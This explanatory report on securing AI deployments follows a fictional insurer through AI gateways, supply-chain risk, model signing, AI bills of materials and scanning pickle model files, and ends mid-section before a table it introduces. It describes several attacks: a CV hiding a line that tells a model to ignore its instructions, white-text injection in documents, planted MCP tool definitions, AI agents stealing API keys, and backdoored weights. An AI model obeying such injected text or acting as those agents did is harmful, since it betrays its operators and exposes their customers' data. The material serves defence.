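# Securing AI Systems Against Cyber Attack: Supply Chain, Intrusion Detection and Vulnerability Repair

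## What an AI deployment consists of and how it is attacked

An AI deployment is a trained model together with everything an organisation runs so that people can use it. This includes the server that answers requests, the documents and databases the model draws on, any tools it can use, and the underlying cloud accounts and chips. Securing a deployment means keeping attackers out of every part of it, noticing when one gets in, and finding and fixing the weaknesses that let them in. Most of this is ordinary computer security, so a company that already patches its servers and protects its passwords has done some of the work. The rest is needed because the model differs from other software in ways that matter to an attacker.

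Attackers' interest in these systems rose steeply during 2026. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, runs MadPot, a network of decoy servers that imitate popular software and record attacks. According to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026), attempts to exploit known weaknesses in AI software on the decoys rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. Attempts against all the other technologies AWS monitors grew by about 80%. The median time between switching on a new decoy and the first attack on its AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes. These figures come from a company that sells cloud services and cover only attacks on decoys, so they measure what attackers are looking for, not how many companies they broke into.

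### One request, followed through the system

Marlpit Insurance and all figures about it are invented. The insurer has 800 employees and runs three AI systems. The first is an AI gateway, which routes requests from applications to several model providers and holds the keys for them. The second is a document-search assistant for claims staff. The third is a self-hosted open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run it on their own machines. Marlpit wanted to keep customers' medical details on its own network, so it downloaded the model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face that offers models and datasets. It then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on 40,000 old claims.

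A claims handler asks the assistant whether a customer's policy covers a burst pipe in a house that stood empty for six weeks. The assistant is an ordinary web application. It checks the handler's login and searches an index of policies, letters and internal guidance for relevant passages. Engineers call these passages retrieved data, to distinguish them from the training data that produced the weights.

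The assistant then joins Marlpit's standing instructions, the handler's question and the retrieved passages into one piece of text, the prompt, and sends it to the gateway. It also sends a virtual key, a password that the gateway issued and that works nowhere else. The gateway looks up the key, checks the assistant's spending limit and picks a destination. It sends general questions to one of two outside providers, replacing the virtual key with Marlpit's real API key, a string of characters that gives software access to a paid service and identifies the account to bill. This question names a customer, so the gateway sends it to the model on Marlpit's own servers.

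The inference server is the software that loads the model and answers requests to it. When it starts up, it reads the weights from the model file and copies them into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic. To answer a request, the model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

The model's output may be a call to a tool instead of an answer. Marlpit's assistant is an agent, a model connected to tools so that its output can cause actions. To find out when the customer reported the house empty, the model outputs a call to a claims-lookup tool. The assistant reaches this tool through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which offers tools or data to agents using a common standard. The lookup runs, the assistant adds the claim record to the prompt, and the model continues from the longer text.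 The finished answer returns through the gateway, which logs both the prompt and the answer.

The deployment has two other parts that the request doesn't pass through, the build pipeline and the cloud accounts. The build pipeline automatically collects Marlpit's own code, several hundred open-source packages and the model file, and installs the result on the servers. The cloud accounts contain the servers, storage and databases, and give each running program an identity with a list of permissions.

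| Marlpit's system | Credentials it holds or can use | Data it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| AI gateway | API keys for two outside providers; the master key that controls the gateway; virtual keys for 14 applications; the password to the gateway's database; its own cloud identity | Thirty days of prompts and answers from every application |
| Document-search assistant | One virtual key; a password for the document index; use of the claims-lookup tool, which runs under the gateway's cloud identity because that was quicker to set up | 250,000 documents, including letters and estimates that customers sent in; claim records |
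| Self-hosted model and its inference server | A cloud identity that can read the model storage; a download token for the model hub | The fine-tuned weights; the 40,000 claims used for fine-tuning, in the same storage; every prompt that names a customer |

Marlpit wrote very little of this itself. An AI system's supply chain is everything it depends on that is obtained from others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance released with agencies from seven other countries, divides this supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Marlpit buys or downloads something in each category, and a weakness in any of them makes its own system vulnerable.

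### What carries over from ordinary software security

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system's owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw, often a short program. Once a vulnerability in a product becomes public, it usually receives a CVE, an identifier that lets vendors, customers and scanning tools refer to the same flaw. Remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own program on someone else's machine over a network, is among the worst results of an exploit because the attacker's program can use whatever the hijacked program could.

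*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, describes how attackers could combine two weaknesses in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program. CVE-2026-42271 allowed a logged-in user to run commands on the gateway's machine through a function meant for testing MCP servers. CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in a web component called Starlette, could weaken the login check in some configurations. Together, they gave remote code execution to people without a password if a vulnerable gateway was open to the internet. Microsoft thinks an intruder probably got in this way in one of three break-ins it investigated. Neither flaw involves machine learning, and both would be just as serious in a payroll system.

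The Australian Cyber Security Centre also says that the precautions for any new software, system or dataset apply equally to AI components, and that most risks to AI hardware mirror those to conventional machines. It describes attackers who publish packages under names resembling those of popular ones, and a 2024 case in which someone compromised a published AI library so that people who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. The agency also recommends least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. Marlpit's claims-lookup tool, for example, needs to read claim records but does not need to change payments or use the gateway's cloud identity.

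### What differs

Some model files can run code when a program loads them. Saving a model to a file is called serialisation, and some file formats store instructions for rebuilding the model along with its numbers. The loading program carries out those instructions, so an attacker can add their own and have them run on the computer of an engineer who assumes the download is only data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites research from 2025 in which malicious files of this kind were still reaching popular sharing sites without triggering the sites' security checks. Other formats cannot execute code, and the agency finds that they rarely have significant downsides.

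A model's weights can be tampered with even if they are stored in a harmless file format. Reviewers can't check weights line by line as they would source code, because a model like Marlpit's has billions of them and no single number has a meaning that a reviewer could check. Someone who alters the weights can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The model otherwise performs normally. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that such changes are hard to detect before testing. Even a test will miss a backdoor if nobody tries the trigger.

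An attacker may not need to alter the model file. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that, in a demonstration, researchers at the University of Toronto flipped a single bit in a GPU's memory and cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The file on disk would still have passed any check. An operator would notice a model that had stopped working far sooner than one that misbehaves on a rare phrase, but the demonstration shows that accelerators need protection too.

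Models also do not reliably separate instructions from data. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may comply. David C wrote the piece because he kept meeting security professionals who mistook prompt injection for a new form of an old problem.

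In SQL injection, the older problem, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He argues from how the models work and offers no proof, and he accepts that training models to put the operator's instructions first, or marking which text is data, can make attacks harder. He advises planning for the attacks that get through. If a model can call tools, he writes, the plan should cover any damage an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

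An attacker could easily find a way into Marlpit's system, because customers send in documents and the assistant retrieves them. A repair estimate could contain a line of white text on a white page. No handler would see it, but it would enter the prompt with the rest of the passage and could influence a call to the claims-lookup tool.

Finally, gateways gather many credentials in one place. According to Microsoft, a LiteLLM gateway may hold or fetch provider keys, master keys, records of virtual keys, database connection strings, routing settings and the policies of the teams that use it. Jason Soroko of the certificate company Sectigo, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026) on an attack against one such gateway, adds prompts and logs to the list. Microsoft advises companies to treat gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", the most protected tier, and to guard them as closely as password vaults and other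 systems that concentrate secrets.

Many companies do not yet do so. Voice&Data's *AI infrastructure opens new gateways to cloud compromise* reports that TrendAI, a unit of the security vendor Trend Micro, counted more than 23,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet, over 3,000 of them with MCP switched on. This is a vendor's figure, and a reachable gateway is not necessarily exploitable. More important for Marlpit, TrendAI also observed that some deployments run the agent's tools under the same cloud identity as the gateway, so one remote code execution flaw could expose credentials and service accounts in several cloud environments at once.

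### What attackers want

| Aim | Parts that expose it | At Marlpit |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | AI gateway, MCP servers, build pipeline, cloud accounts | Provider keys, the master key, the gateway's cloud identity |
| Computing power | Accelerators and servers; any key to a paid model | The GPUs; the accounts with two outside providers |
| Confidential data | Document index, tools, training data, prompt logs | Claim records, customers' letters, thirty days of prompts |
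| The weights | Model storage, inference server, build pipeline | The fine-tuned version only |
| Altered behaviour | Training and retrieved data, model files, tool descriptions, accelerator memory | Wrong decisions on claims; misuse of the lookup tool |

Credentials come first because they give access to everything else in the table. CJ Moses of Amazon reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026 the company's decoys recorded campaigns in which criminals used AI agents built on ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing defences. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that in the largest campaign the agents searched for exposed gateways and AI applications, extracted the API keys and checked that they worked. The attackers then used the stolen keys to pay for the model use needed to find more keys. The agents' records named hundreds of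 targets, though Amazon cautions that not all of them were breached. Attackers also look for credentials in running programs, as well as in files. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that intruders queried the running gateway program for its master key, which is one reason why a company with a compromised gateway has to review every credential and service the gateway could reach.

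Attackers steal computing power either by running their own programs on the victim's machines, usually to mine cryptocurrency, or by using the victim's keys to run models at the victim's expense. Security researchers call the second practice LLMJacking, and Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports demand for the credentials on underground markets. Mining drains resources slowly, but stolen model access can run up a large bill within hours. In cases that Google's incident-response arm Mandiant handled, charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and in some attacks reached $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Marlpit's spending limits apply to its virtual keys, so a thief who steals the provider keys bypasses both the gateway and the limits.

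Attackers have long sought confidential data, and AI systems bring more of it together. An index that serves a whole department holds documents that used to be in separate folders, and the gateway's log holds whatever employees typed. In one of the Mandiant cases, the intruder searched the tables of a data warehouse for sensitive columns, database credentials and administrator passwords.

The value of stolen weights depends on who trained them. For a company that sells access to its own model, they may be its most valuable possession. Marlpit's base model is free to download, so only the fine-tuned version is worth stealing, partly because it might reveal the claims it was trained on. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that adversaries may be able to extract training data from a model that no longer has access to that data. An attacker with a stolen API key can also copy much of what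 a model can do without touching its weights. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* explains this technique, called distillation, in which someone sends a model a large number of queries and trains a smaller model on the replies.

An attacker can change an AI system's behaviour through its data, weights, prompt or tools. In August 2026 an intruder tried to load false tool definitions onto one of AWS's decoy MCP servers. According to Infobae, the definitions would have instructed an agent to send credentials to an outside server, write a ransomware script or ignore its safety rules. The server did not register them, and AWS found no sign that any agent had used them, so the incident is evidence only of intent.

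A single intrusion can pursue several of these aims in a row. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes an attack on another decoy MCP server, which AWS attributes with moderate confidence to an AI agent working on its own. The agent went through the list of tools and within 348 milliseconds had picked the one that supplied cloud credentials, all of them fake. It tested the credentials within ten seconds, opened a second connection to the machine and took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. It set up scheduled tasks to keep its access, mapped the storage and user accounts, requested a key to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and tried five ways of getting data out. On Marlpit's network, an intruder who took over the MCP server behind the claims-lookup tool would start with the gateway's own cloud identity.

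## Listing components and verifying their origin

When an engineer let Marlpit's claims-lookup tool run under the gateway's cloud identity, nobody wrote it down. A company can't remove a risky connection it doesn't know about, so securing an AI deployment starts with an inventory of every AI system in use and what each one can reach. For the parts inside those systems, a bill of materials lists what went into a model, and a signature lets a computer check that a file is the one its publisher released.

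### Building the inventory

Marlpit's security team starts with the systems it already manages, which appear in the gateway's settings and the build pipeline. Next it checks cloud bills for rented GPUs and network logs for large downloads from model hubs, to find models that employees host themselves. Services that employees signed up for without approval take longest to find because they leave traces only in expense claims, login records and network traffic to AI companies.

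In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) suggest sorting network traffic by whether it comes from staff, ordinary automated jobs, AI tools or outside. They admit that people and bots are hard to tell apart in outside traffic, but they see value in tracking connections to model registries and dataset sources because these connections can reveal an attempted supply chain attack.

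Each item then needs an owner, a named person with the authority to switch it off. The team also records which credentials the item holds, what data it can read and what it can change. The team should take these facts from the permissions in the cloud account, because an owner will usually describe what a system is meant to do rather than everything it can do. Marlpit's head of claims systems, for example, would have said, truthfully, that the lookup tool reads claim records.

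The team ranks each item by the worst that an attacker with full control of it could read, change or spend. This includes anything the attacker could reach through the item's connections, so the lookup tool, which runs under the gateway's cloud identity, gets the gateway's rank. The team can assess the likelihood of an attack later, because it changes whenever someone finds a new vulnerability. Marlpit's register has six entries, three more than its managers expected.

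| Item | How the team found it | Owner | What it can reach | Rank by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI gateway | Already managed | Head of platform engineering | Provider keys, all applications' prompts, its cloud identity | 1 |
| Document-search assistant and claims-lookup tool | Already managed | Head of claims systems | 250,000 documents, claim records, the gateway's cloud identity | 1 |
| Self-hosted model | Already managed | Head of data science | Fine-tuned weights, 40,000 claims | 2 |
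| Summary feature in the claims-management product | Supplier's release notes | Head of claims systems | All open claims | 2 |
| Test inference server | Cloud bill | None, until the head of data science took it on | An old copy of the weights, 2,000 claims | 3 |
| Meeting transcription service | Expense claims from 22 staff | Head of sales | Recordings of customer calls | 3 |

The summary feature arrived in a routine update to a product that Marlpit had used for years. Megas and colleagues warn that suppliers increasingly build AI into existing systems, which makes an inventory hard to keep current, and that such features can be hard to identify in third-party products. A network scan might have missed this one because the supplier runs the model on its own servers. Marlpit now asks every software supplier about AI features when its contract is due for renewal, and repeats the whole search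 each quarter.

### What an AI bill of materials holds

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their versions and licences. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models, datasets and their documentation. These lists are mainly useful when someone discovers a flaw in a component, because a company with up-to-date bills can search them for the component's name instead of inspecting every server.

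Two formats dominate. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, and according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) it is now also an international standard, ECMA-424. The Linux Foundation maintains the other, SPDX. Both began as formats for ordinary software and have since added fields for AI. A short bill for Marlpit's self-hosted model, written out as a table, would look like this:

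| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Marlpit claims model, version 3 |
| Derived from | The base model's name, publisher and exact revision on the model hub |
| Files | Weights, configuration, tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and prompt template, with a hash of each |
| Licence | The base model's licence; commercial use allowed |
| Training data | Base model: publisher does not disclose it. Fine-tuning: 40,000 old claims, with extraction date and hash |
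| Software | Inference server and version; link to an SBOM of several hundred packages |
| Known limitations | Marlpit has not tested it on commercial policies |
| Signatures | Base model: none. Fine-tuned version: Marlpit's build pipeline |

Software can fill in much of an AI bill of materials automatically, but only from what the publisher provides. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, measured how much publishers provide. They collected 2.9 million public model records from Hugging Face, kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, and ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on them. The generator produces a CycloneDX file for each model and scores the file out of 100 for how many fields could be filled. The fields that CycloneDX requires were always present. Fields on limitations, safety risks, environmental impact and responsible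 use were often weak or missing, and many models lacked a meaningful description.

The required fields do little more than identify the model, so a bill of materials can be formally valid and still give a buyer almost no information about it. Even a high score would not show that the information is accurate, because the score measures only whether the publisher filled in the fields. A false statement about training data would count as much as a true one.

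Bills of materials also leave out components. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a study in which automatically generated software bills consistently listed fewer components than the programs contained. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reviews research reporting that models' dependencies on one another are often implicit and poorly tracked. A model's page may therefore not mention every model it descends from.

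A bill for the self-hosted model doesn't cover the model inside Marlpit's claims-management product, and only the supplier could write a bill for that one. Marlpit also never receives the model files from its two outside providers, so it can record a model's name and the date but can't hash the files, and a provider could change the model without changing its name. A bill doesn't normally list what a system has permission to do, so Marlpit has to keep the inventory as well.

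### How model signing works

The case for signing models rests on a comparison with software packages. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that users of open models face a problem similar to that of users of open-source packages. In both cases, people build on files published by strangers, who built on other strangers' files, and tampering at any point affects everyone further along. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* summarizes the proposed remedies as signatures and signed records of origin.

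The comparison holds less well for checking the contents. A programmer can often rebuild a package from its source code, but Marlpit has neither the training data nor the computing power to rebuild its base model. It therefore depends far more on knowing who published the file.

Signing takes four steps:

1. **Hash the files.** The publisher's software runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string.
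2. **Sign the list of hashes.** The software puts the file names and hashes into a list and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one.
3. **Record the signature.** The publisher releases the signature alongside the model. It may also enter it in a public log to which anyone can add but from which nobody can delete unnoticed.
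4. **Verify before loading.** The user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the signed list. If a file differs, is missing or does not belong, the software refuses to load the model.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, standardises this procedure. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), an OMS signature covers the hashes of the files in a model directory, which can include configuration and templates as well as weights. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key, with a certificate from an authority, or through Sigstore, a free signing service.

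Sigstore lets publishers sign components with a private key that needs to last only a few minutes, which reduces the risk that the key will be lost or stolen. *Sentry* (2025) describes how this works. The signer proves their identity through OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "log in with" buttons, and Sigstore ties that identity to the signing key with a certificate. A public transparency log records the identity and the signature. Publishers who check this log can spot signatures that someone else made in their name.

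The user has to specify whose signature to accept. Anyone with an email account can obtain a valid Sigstore signature, including an attacker who uploads a tampered copy of a popular model. A check that only tests whether a signature is valid will accept the tampered copy. Marlpit's rule has to specify which account must have signed each model.

The publisher of Marlpit's base model does not sign its releases. Marlpit therefore compared its download with the hashes on the publisher's page, tested the model, fine-tuned it and signed the result in its own build pipeline. The signature lets Marlpit detect whether someone with access to the model storage has swapped the weights, but it can't show where the base model came from. Because the files may stay in storage for months, the inference server verifies them every time it starts.

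A signature identifies who vouches for a file, while a provenance attestation is a signed statement of how the file was made. Marlpit's pipeline could attest that it produced version 3 from a particular base model, set of 40,000 claims and version of the training code. If the company later found that someone had tampered with the claims, it could look up which versions of the model had used them. The in-toto framework sets out how to write such statements, and SLSA defines levels of maturity for the pipelines that produce them.

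*Attesting LLM Pipelines (2026)* proposes a gate before production that admits a model only if it has the required attestations, and that records each decision for auditors. It is a position paper and leaves experiments to future work. Erfan and colleagues describe a working tool, AIBoMGen, that writes and signs a bill of materials while a model is training, so nobody has to reconstruct the bill from a web page afterwards.

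### Who signs, and what a signature leaves open

The clearest example of adoption is NVIDIA, which uses OMS to sign all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC. But one large publisher's practice is little evidence of how widely the millions of models on Hugging Face are signed, and most of Marlpit's downloads come from there. Checking signatures also lags behind signing models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* found that enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual job. Marlpit had to add the check to its own start-up script, and an engineer in a hurry could remove it.

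A verified signature shows only that the files are the ones the signer signed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes, for both data and models, that hashes and signatures verify integrity against the source but do not reveal changes made before publication. A signature would still be valid if the publisher's training data contained a backdoor, if its model file contained malicious code, or if an intruder signed the file from the publisher's account.

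A signature can also cover too few of a model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack in which someone takes a harmless model, changes the surrounding code and metadata but not the weights, and re-uploads the bundle as if it were the official release. Existing defences rarely cover text files such as prompt templates. A user who checked only the weights would find nothing wrong, so Marlpit signs the whole directory.

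*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* takes its title from another difference, between the file a publisher signs and the file a company runs. Many companies quantise a model before using it, which means storing the weights less precisely so that they take up less memory. This produces a new file with a new hash, so the publisher's signature no longer applies. If Marlpit quantised its model, it would have to sign the new file itself and attest to how it made the conversion. If it downloaded a version that a stranger had quantised, it couldn't use the original publisher's signature to verify the file.

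Research on attestations has not closed these gaps. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that there is still no efficient way to cryptographically bind attestations about training data to the model trained on it. Marlpit's attestation about its 40,000 claims is therefore only as trustworthy as the pipeline that signed it. The paper adds that current checks cover the model file but not the complete environment that runs it.

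### What the NSA and its partners ask of buyers

The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published its supply chain guidance in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other partners. The NSA lists the new edition under 13 March. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the centre's summary of the changes, lists new sections on assessing the supply chain, revising risk management, quarantining and testing outside data, and testing models' performance.

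The agencies ask buyers to require an AIBOM and an SBOM, or equivalent documents, and to keep them up to date. Buyers should prefer models whose documentation lists their training data sources and known limitations. They should also keep a registry of the model versions they have verified, tested and approved, and repeat the checks for each new version. Data from outside should go onto an isolated system first and move to internal systems only after automated tests.

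Much of the guidance concerns suppliers. It advises buyers to check a vendor's security, data handling and suppliers before signing a contract, and to make sure the vendor will report vulnerabilities and incidents. The agencies suggest contract terms that restrict the vendor's use of the buyer's data for training, control where the data is stored, grant audit rights, require continuity of service and divide responsibility for security. They also provide a question to ask vendors about each type of component, such as "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" Marlpit's contract with one of its two model providers has a clause on training but no audit rights, and Marlpit, with 800 people, may be too small to negotiate them.

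The guidance is limited as a checklist because it leaves each organisation to decide which measures come first, and the agencies acknowledge that it is hard to verify how well many security tools work. They also recommend reproducible builds, in which a developer releases the components and instructions so that users can build the model and compare the result, but few buyers could afford to do that for a large language model.

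### NIST's Profile and control overlays

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of software. The Cyber AI Profile, published in December 2025 as draft IR 8596, adds advice on AI to those outcomes. It gives every outcome a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 3 in each of three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The table below lists the priorities for securing AI systems, and its last column shows what a reviewer could ask Marlpit to produce.

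| Outcome in the draft | Priority | Evidence from Marlpit |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of software, services and systems (ID.AM-02) | 2 | The register; a sample of AI traffic from last month's logs, to see whether every service appears in it |
| Map of network traffic and data flows (ID.AM-03) | 1 | A diagram that shows AI traffic separately, including connections to model hubs |
| Inventory of data and its origins (ID.AM-07) | 1 | The source of the 40,000 claims and a record of every change to them |
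| Security terms in suppliers' contracts (GV.SC-05) | 2 | Both model providers' contracts; the supplier's answers about the summary feature |
| Authenticity checks before purchase and use (ID.RA-09) | 2 | The log of signature checks each time the inference server started |

An inventory of data matters more than an inventory of software because an AI system depends on its data in a way that most programs do not. Megas and colleagues want companies to treat data supply chains as seriously as software supply chains and to record how they transform data during training, since an unexplained change could be a sign of poisoning.

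For many outcomes, the draft says only that "standard cybersecurity practices apply", sometimes with a reason. Its entry on authenticity, for example, refers to hardware and software, explains that the methods of checking them do not change for AI, and does not mention signing models. A reviewer who relied on that entry alone could approve a company that verifies its packages but never checks its model weights.

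NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) reports that commenters on the draft also asked how NIST had set the priorities, and why the same outcome could rank differently in the three areas. One option NIST gave them was to drop the priorities. In a discussion paper for the same session, NIST (2026) conceded that the right order depends on how an organisation uses AI and how mature it is. Participants at a workshop in January had asked for consistent terminology and worked use cases, as NIST reports, and had asked how long the Profile would stay current.

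NIST intends its control overlays to supply more of the detail. Its SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security measures, called controls, and an overlay is a selection of these controls adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. Organisations will be free to adopt all, some or none of the suggestions.

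Neither project had produced a final document by late 2026. Both were renamed because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page listed the Profile's status as "Reviewing Comments", with no newer draft. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page, updated on 20 October, listed nothing newer than an outline from January. NIST had originally aimed to publish a first draft of the overlays early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025.

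The outline covers predictive AI, meaning models that classify or score. Marlpit's systems generate text and call tools, and the overlays for those are only planned. The company may still be unable to ignore the drafts. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* argues that the Profile, although not binding, could become a benchmark for regulators and for plaintiffs who claim a company was careless.

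In the meantime, a reviewer can work from the existing catalogue, because NIST expects most controls for AI systems to resemble those for other software. A companion document, SP 800-53A, explains how to assess each control by examining records, interviewing staff and running tests. Control CM-8 covers inventories, and SI-7 covers the integrity of software and information. To test SI-7 at Marlpit, the reviewer could change one byte in a copy of the model directory and start a spare inference server from it. If the model loads, the signature check is not working.

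## Checking model files for malicious code

A signed model file can still contain malicious code, so Marlpit needs to know what loading a downloaded model would do before anyone loads it. The effect of loading a file depends mainly on its format.

### Why loading a model can run a program

Most machine learning software uses Python, whose standard module for saving objects to disk is called pickle. A model in memory is a nested structure of layers, settings and arrays of numbers, often including object types its developer defined. Pickle can save almost any such structure because it records the steps for rebuilding it. When the file is loaded, a small interpreter called the pickle virtual machine carries out these steps in order. It keeps unfinished parts on a stack, where each step can add or remove an item.

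*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the steps in loading a model file that matter for security into imports, invocations and alterations. An import fetches a function or class by name from the Python libraries on the computer. An invocation calls it with values from the file, and an alteration changes an existing object. A harmless file might import the class for a layer, call it with the layer's dimensions and fill in the weights. A malicious file can import a function that runs operating system commands and call it with a command the attacker chose. The interpreter cannot distinguish the malicious file from the harmless one, so the command runs during loading, with the permissions of whoever loaded the file.

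Pickle's documentation warns against loading untrusted files, yet the format remains common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based models in 929 of these repositories (9.3%), including models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. File names don't reliably show whether a model uses pickle, because frameworks often pack the pickle instructions inside an archive, and some files with a typical pickle extension contain none.

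### What safer formats and restricted loading leave open

Safetensors, the best-known alternative, stores the names, shapes and values of a model's arrays. A safetensors file contains no instructions for the program reading it to follow, so the simple attack described above is impossible. GGUF, another common format for language models, also limits files to fixed types of data.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that sharing only a model's weights shifts the trust problem to the code the user still needs for the architecture, any unusual layers and the preparation of inputs. If the Transformers library doesn't already include the architecture, the model's repository can supply its own Python files, which Transformers will download and run if the programmer sets the `trust_remote_code` option. A repository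 with safe weights can therefore still run untrusted code. Configuration files carry a similar risk. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* cites research on malicious configurations that trigger code during loading, with no change to the model file.

The framework that reads a supposedly safe format can itself have flaws. Keras, which is used to build neural networks, has a newer file format and a "safe mode" meant to block dangerous content. In early 2025, researchers disclosed CVE-2025-1550, a flaw that let an attacker run code through this format even with safe mode on. Hugging Face added a rule for it from one of its scanning partners, but Digregorio and colleagues report that other scanners on the site still missed examples weeks later.

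PyTorch, the framework behind many pickle files, has a restricted loading mode, `weights_only`, that still reads pickle but refuses any import that isn't on a short list of approved functions. Current versions switch it on by default. However, many harmless models need functions outside the list. In a test by Digregorio and colleagues, the mode blocked 96 of 254 harmless models. Some publishers, including Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO models for recognising objects in images, require users to turn the mode off, which removes the restriction on what the file can import.

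### Scanners, policies and sandboxes

Scanners inspect a file before anyone loads it, and most check the names of the functions it imports. ModelScan mainly looks for functions on a forbidden list, Fickling flags anything outside an approved list, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two methods. Names are a weak guide to intent because safe and malicious files can import the same function. For example, many YOLO models use a general Python function that looks up part of an object, and attackers use it too. Scanners therefore raise false alarms if they forbid this function and may miss attacks if they permit it.

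*PickleBall* (2025) describes a tool that writes a separate list of approved functions for each kind of model. It analyses the source code of the library that made the model to work out which functions are needed to rebuild it, and blocks everything else during loading. In its developers' test, the tool blocked 51 of 252 harmless models, 36 of them YOLO models with customised parts. Digregorio and colleagues repeated the test on almost the same collection and found that the tool caught all the malicious models. A company can use it only if it has the library's source code and knows which class of model to expect.

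DITTO, the scanner built by Qin and colleagues, also considers what a file does with each function. It lets the real framework find the pickle instructions, then intercepts them and simulates rebuilding the saved objects without running anything dangerous. It discards the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which judges whether they belong to normal loading. In one malicious file, this filtering reduced 258 steps to two, which passed text from the file to a function that executes text as code.

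The developers tested DITTO three times on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. It caught every malicious model and raised an average of seven false alarms per test, or 0.7% of the harmless models. Its accuracy depends on which language model it uses. When they replaced the default with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that only printed a message. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. The language model also reads material that an attacker wrote, which exposes the scanner to prompt injection. In a preliminary test, DITTO recognised an attack that included a misleading comment, but one test is little evidence that it can resist an attacker who keeps trying.

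Digregorio and colleagues built MOAT, a tool that runs a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a suspicious program can't harm anything important. MOAT records the model's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, connecting to a network or starting another program. Models in the same framework make very similar requests, so the researchers could list the expected ones for each framework and stage of use, based on 600 models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. Each list has between 4 and 21 entries. MOAT treats any other request as suspicious, whatever the model's file format.

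They then collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face and tested the 77,974 that didn't need extra software. MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. Their behaviour ranged from running commands to giving an attacker remote control. The researchers inspected only the flagged files, so they couldn't tell from this test how many malicious files MOAT missed. In a separate test, MOAT caught all 31 demonstration attacks, including four that used a flaw not yet public.

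The table combines two comparisons. Qin and colleagues used the 1,051 models described above. Digregorio and colleagues used 254 harmless and 80 malicious models, mostly with earlier researchers' labels.

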